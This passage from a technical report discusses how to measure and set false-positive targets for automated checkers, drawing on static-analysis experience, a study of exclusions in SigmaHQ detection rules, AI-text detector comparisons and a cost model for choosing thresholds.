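With 528 independent outputs and ten attempts, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 1.0%, compared with 0.57% for a single attempt. To show a rate below 0.1% with up to ten attempts, the developer would need 5,296 outputs instead of 2,995. The correction for multiple attempts is invalid once the developer has seen which texts the checker flagged.

A fresh sample is the simpler remedy, and it lets the developer read every false positive. According to Dwork and colleagues, it was the only known safe approach before their work. The developer can randomly divide the collected texts into batches at the start and open a new one for each version of the checker. Someone who keeps opening batches until one shows no false positives still needs the correction for k attempts, because even a poor checker will occasionally produce none by chance.

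Outsiders may want proof that a developer did not swap an unopened batch for an easier one. Morla and colleagues provide this for the unpublished part of AgentFairBench by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. A hash published before testing starts shows that the file stayed the same, but not that the developer never looked at it.

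## When zero false positives is a sensible target

Once developers know a checker's false-positive rate, they must decide whether it is low enough. Zero is the obvious target, but what developers must do to meet it depends on whether it applies to the regression suite, a held-out sample or all future use.

### Where the zero has to hold

| No false positives... | Can a developer achieve it? | What would confirm it? |
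|---|---|---|
| On the regression suite | Yes, by changing the rules until every fixture passes | Running the suite |
| In a stated held-out sample | Often, if the true rate is low for a sample of that size | Judging every flag in the sample |
| Ever, in use | Only for some rules | A proof that the checker flags nothing except violations |

Requiring zero on the suite costs little and prevents old mistakes from returning unnoticed, so it is a sensible condition for every release.

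Whether a checker raises no false positives on a held-out sample depends partly on the sample's size. A checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of raising none on 100 acceptable outputs, but a 5% chance on 2,995. A developer who has to report zero therefore has a reason to keep the sample small. On the larger sample, even a checker that wrongly flags one in 10,000 acceptable outputs would raise at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. A better target is a maximum rate, such as 0.1%, which allows a few false positives if the sample is large enough. One false positive in about 4,750 acceptable outputs supports the same upper limit as none in 2,995.

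A proof can show that a checker will never raise a false positive, which no sample can do, but only if the rule defines a violation as an exact property of the text and the checker flags only texts with that property. The 180-word limit that Wang and colleagues tested nearly meets the first condition. Once the rule states what counts as a word, a program that counts words in the same way can be wrong only if it has a bug. The same is true of a program that enforces a rule that no output may contain a particular secret key.

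Most rules concern meaning, so they have no such definition. A developer could invent one, for instance by banning any sixteen digits in a row instead of card numbers. Every flag would then be correct by definition, but customers would still not receive their sixteen-digit parcel numbers.

### What false flags cost

A low rate can still produce many false flags. A checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that checks a million acceptable responses a day wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, that is about 33 hours of work a day. If the checker blocks what it flags, users lose 1,000 acceptable responses a day.

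People also stop paying attention to a tool that is usually wrong. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or about two to thirteen, were real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation.

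Software companies learned about the effects of false positives from static analysers, programs that look for bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that each day Google's engineers voluntarily fix thousands of the issues these tools find. Reading notes with the same title describe earlier failures. Programmers ignored a dashboard of suspected bugs, and 84% of the findings filed in the bug tracker stayed unfixed. An attempt to show findings during code review also failed, partly because of false positives.

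According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Google later began requiring analysers on its Tricorder platform to keep their false-positive rate below about 10%, because programmers routinely dismissed or disabled analysers with higher rates. Coverity, which sells a static analyser, aimed for less than 20%, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019). Its developers let the tool miss some bugs to avoid many false positives.

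Others consider a rate near 20% workable. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) says that most tools have roughly that rate and that programmers can quickly dismiss a false positive in their own code, though people who don't know the code take longer. *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) also says that rejecting false positives takes little time, but that doing so meets "a disproportionate amount of developer resistance".

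These percentages are shares of reports, so they limit one minus precision rather than the false-positive rate as defined here. They also depend on programmers' opinions of the reports. According to notes on the paper *Tricorder*, users regard any report they did not want as a false positive, whatever the tool's developer thinks. A limit of 10% can be very strict for a checker that looks for rare violations. With a recall of 80% and a prevalence of 1%, keeping false flags to 10% of all flags requires a false-positive rate of at most about 0.09%.

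Google was more careful with checks that stop a program from building. Before it could enable one, a dedicated team had to fix all the existing code that triggered it. The check then started with no flags, but this was not evidence of a low false-positive rate, because the team had already changed the code it would have flagged. The developer of an output checker can't fix future outputs in advance, but they can run the checker on live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and judge its flags before letting it block.

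### How exemptions accumulate

Programmers often silence a false alarm instead of repairing the analyser. *Quieting the Static* (2023) calls silencing the most popular solution. The developer of an output checker can likewise exempt text the checker wrongly flagged, but exemptions can let real violations through, as they did with the invented rule about passing tests.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to such exemptions over time, using nine years of public history from SigmaHQ, a repository of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Practitioners from many organisations contribute rules, and others use them in their own systems. Each rule may list exclusions, which are cases where it should not raise an alert. One rule looks for programs that access the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because attackers steal passwords that way. In November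 2021, a maintainer dealt with a false alarm by adding the Windows program `taskhostw.exe` to the rule's exclusions.

The repository doesn't mark changes like this as exemptions, so the researchers wrote a program to find them. It examined 8,234 revisions of 2,355 rules. For each revision, it counted the exclusions, the values listed in them, and the conditions that describe what the rule looks for. It recorded an added exclusion if the number of exclusions or listed values rose and the number of conditions did not. The requirement about conditions leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion only to keep the extension from matching too much. Of the 1,642 additions the program found, 503 (31%) only lengthened an existing list, so counting exclusions alone would have missed them.

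To validate the program, one researcher labelled 120 revisions without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The program had recorded half of them as additions. The labeller could not decide on 27. After some corrections to the program, it recorded 58 of the decided revisions as additions, and 48 of these were correct, a precision of 0.83. The researchers estimate its recall at 0.91.

The 120 revisions were not a fully held-out sample, because the researchers rescored the same labels after correcting the program. At least one of the labelled revisions is an example of a fault they corrected. The true precision may therefore be somewhat lower, but this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one they found between additions and withdrawals:

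| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclusions added | 1,642 times |
| Exclusions withdrawn | 304 times |
| Rules that ended with more exclusions, of 559 with any change | 481 |
| Rules that ended with fewer | 37 |
| Exclusions still in force after one year | 89.9% |
| Exclusions still in force after three years | 86.7% |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. Leaving out the twenty busiest days lowers the ratio only to 4.9. The last two rows are estimates that allow for exclusions too recent to have a three-year history. These estimates are probably too low, because the program can attribute a withdrawal to the wrong exclusion in the same rule.

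Some of the recorded withdrawals did not change what a rule excluded. One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component used for backup copies, as ransomware often does before encrypting files. Of its 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force at the end of the study, and maintainers had only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for everything in the two "Program Files" folders, with a comment asking users to replace them with the specific applications they run. Both were unchanged three and a half years later.

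Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because alerts normally prompt people to review a rule, and an exclusion prevents the alert. They did not test this explanation, but two findings fit it. About three quarters of withdrawn exclusions were withdrawn within a year of being added, when somebody was more likely to remember the reason for them. Exclusions also lasted about as long in rules that were the only protection against a kind of attack as in rules with alternatives, so maintainers do not seem to have prioritized the riskier ones.

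The study shows that many exclusions would be easy to exploit, since a program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the excluded file paths simply by choosing the right file name. It does not show how many attacks the rules now miss, or which exclusions were mistakes, because it includes no data from organisations using the rules. It is also unclear how many of the additions were responses to false alarms. Maintainers mentioned false positives, noise or legitimate activity in 30.9% of the additions that could be matched to a single explanation, compared with 3.0% of other revisions. The true share is probably higher, because many explanations are too short to give a reason.

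SigmaHQ's rules narrowed even without a target of zero. A team that must eliminate every false positive would have more reason to add exemptions, and it could reach zero by flagging nothing. A target of zero therefore needs a minimum recall. The developer can run each new version on a collection of real violations and reject any exemption that lowers recall below that minimum. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also recommend giving exclusions a review or expiry date and making maintainers justify broad ones before adding them.

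### Ceilings above zero

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that the user of a detector choose a maximum false-positive rate in advance, called a policy cap. The user then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compares how much the detectors miss. The paper applies this method to detectors of machine-written text, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four language models. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that three commercial detectors missed.

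| Cap on false-positive rate | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 51.29% | 1.76% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 23.04% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 2.91% | 13.68% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 2.91% | 0.77% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 2.91% | 0.00% | 0.05% |

GPTZero's results show that a strict cap on false positives can make a good detector useless. It gave nearly every passage either a very high or a very low score, so changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left its false-positive rate at 0.71%. The only way to stay below a 0.5% cap was to flag nothing, which produced no false positives but missed every machine-written passage.

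Some researchers instead report detection at a single false-positive rate, such as 1%. This is simpler, but the choice of rate can change which detector looks better. OriginalityAI missed less AI-generated text than GPTZero at false-positive rates of 0.5% and 5%, but at 1% GPTZero missed less of the text from three of the four models.

A cap on the false-positive rate is also only as reliable as the text used to set the threshold. Jabarian and Imas set their thresholds on the same passages they used to report results. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is too low for a sample of 1,992 passages, because a single false positive is a rate of 0.05%. OriginalityAI and Pangram both had that rate under the strictest cap. The rate can be much higher on new text. A detector that Visokay and colleagues had set to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English.

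*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limited the share of warnings that could be false. It asked AI agents to write checkers for 300 known security flaws, then ran each checker on code other than the versions supplied with the task. A language model judged at most ten of each checker's warnings, and the checker failed if more than 25% of those were false. A checker with ten judged warnings could therefore pass with two false ones.

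Raising this ceiling from 10% to 50% only increased the share of attempts that passed all the benchmark's tests from 32.05% to 32.83%. One reason is that most successful checkers had raised no warnings to judge (1,566 of 1,940 in one set of runs). He and colleagues caution that "a clean scan does not establish perfect precision".

Ten warnings are also too few to reliably enforce a 25% ceiling. If 30% of a checker's warnings are false and the ten are a random sample, the checker still has a 38% chance of passing. When He and colleagues had the model judge every recorded warning, 81 of the 1,940 checkers that had passed exceeded the ceiling.

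### Choosing a rate from the costs

None of these limits takes account of what a false flag costs. Suppose a website that accepts only human writing receives 10,000 texts, of which 500 are machine-written. Each one it misses costs $20. It can use OriginalityAI at any of the five settings, with the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured for human passages and Claude Opus 4's text. The cost of errors is

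total cost = false flags × cost of a false flag + missed violations × cost of a miss

A false flag costs $2 if a reviewer checks the text, $200 if the site automatically rejects it, and $2,000 if the site publicly bans the author. The number of texts and all the dollar amounts are invented.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Missed | Cost with review | Cost with rejection | Cost with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
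| No checker | 0 | 500 | $10,000 | **$10,000** for comparison | **$10,000** |
| 0.05% | 5 | 256 | $5,139 | **$6,079** | $14,629 |
| 0.55% | 52 | 115 | $2,409 | $12,754 | $106,804 |
| 1.04% | 99 | 68 | $1,566 | $21,128 | $198,968 |
| 4.76% | 452 | 4 | **$981** | $90,517 | $904,477 |
| 8.76% | 832 | 0 | $1,664 | $166,440 | $1,664,400 |

Bold marks the lowest cost for each use, apart from the $10,000 given for comparison under rejection. The site should accept a false-positive rate of nearly 5% with review and choose the strictest setting with automatic rejection. It should not use the detector at all for public bans, so the best tolerance there is zero.

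The same checker therefore needs a much stricter limit for blocking than for review. In this example, sending flagged texts to a reviewer instead of rejecting them cuts the lowest achievable cost from $6,079 to $981, which saves more than any change of threshold could. This assumes that the reviewers judge correctly and have time for every flagged text, including the 452 false flags.

In general, a checker is worth using at a given setting only if the number of correct flags per false flag is higher than the cost of a false flag divided by the cost of a miss. OriginalityAI's strictest setting gives about 51 correct flags for each false one, so it is worth using as long as a false flag costs less than about 51 times the $20 cost of a miss, or $1,025. To decide whether to loosen the threshold, the site should apply the same test to the additional flags alone. Moving from 0.05% to 0.55% adds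 about three correct flags for each false one, so it is worthwhile only if a false flag costs less than about $60.

The share of texts that are machine-written matters as much as the harm each kind of error does. If only 50 of the 10,000 texts were machine-written, the strictest setting would produce about five correct flags per false one. Automatic rejection would then do more harm than it prevented, because a false flag does ten times as much harm as a miss.

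A false-positive rate close to zero is a sensible target in many more situations when the detector is better. At its strictest setting, Pangram caught more than 98% of the machine-written passages, so a looser setting could catch few more. With the original 500 machine-written texts, the strictest setting is the cheapest of Pangram's five whenever a false positive costs between about $3 and $2,070.

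The calculation is least reliable when a site can tolerate very few false positives. OriginalityAI's measured rate of 0.05% comes from a single false positive, and the true rate could plausibly be 0.25%. At that rate, automatic rejection would cost about $9,900, hardly less than using no checker. A site that plans to reject flagged texts automatically therefore needs a much larger held-out sample than one that sends them to a reviewer.
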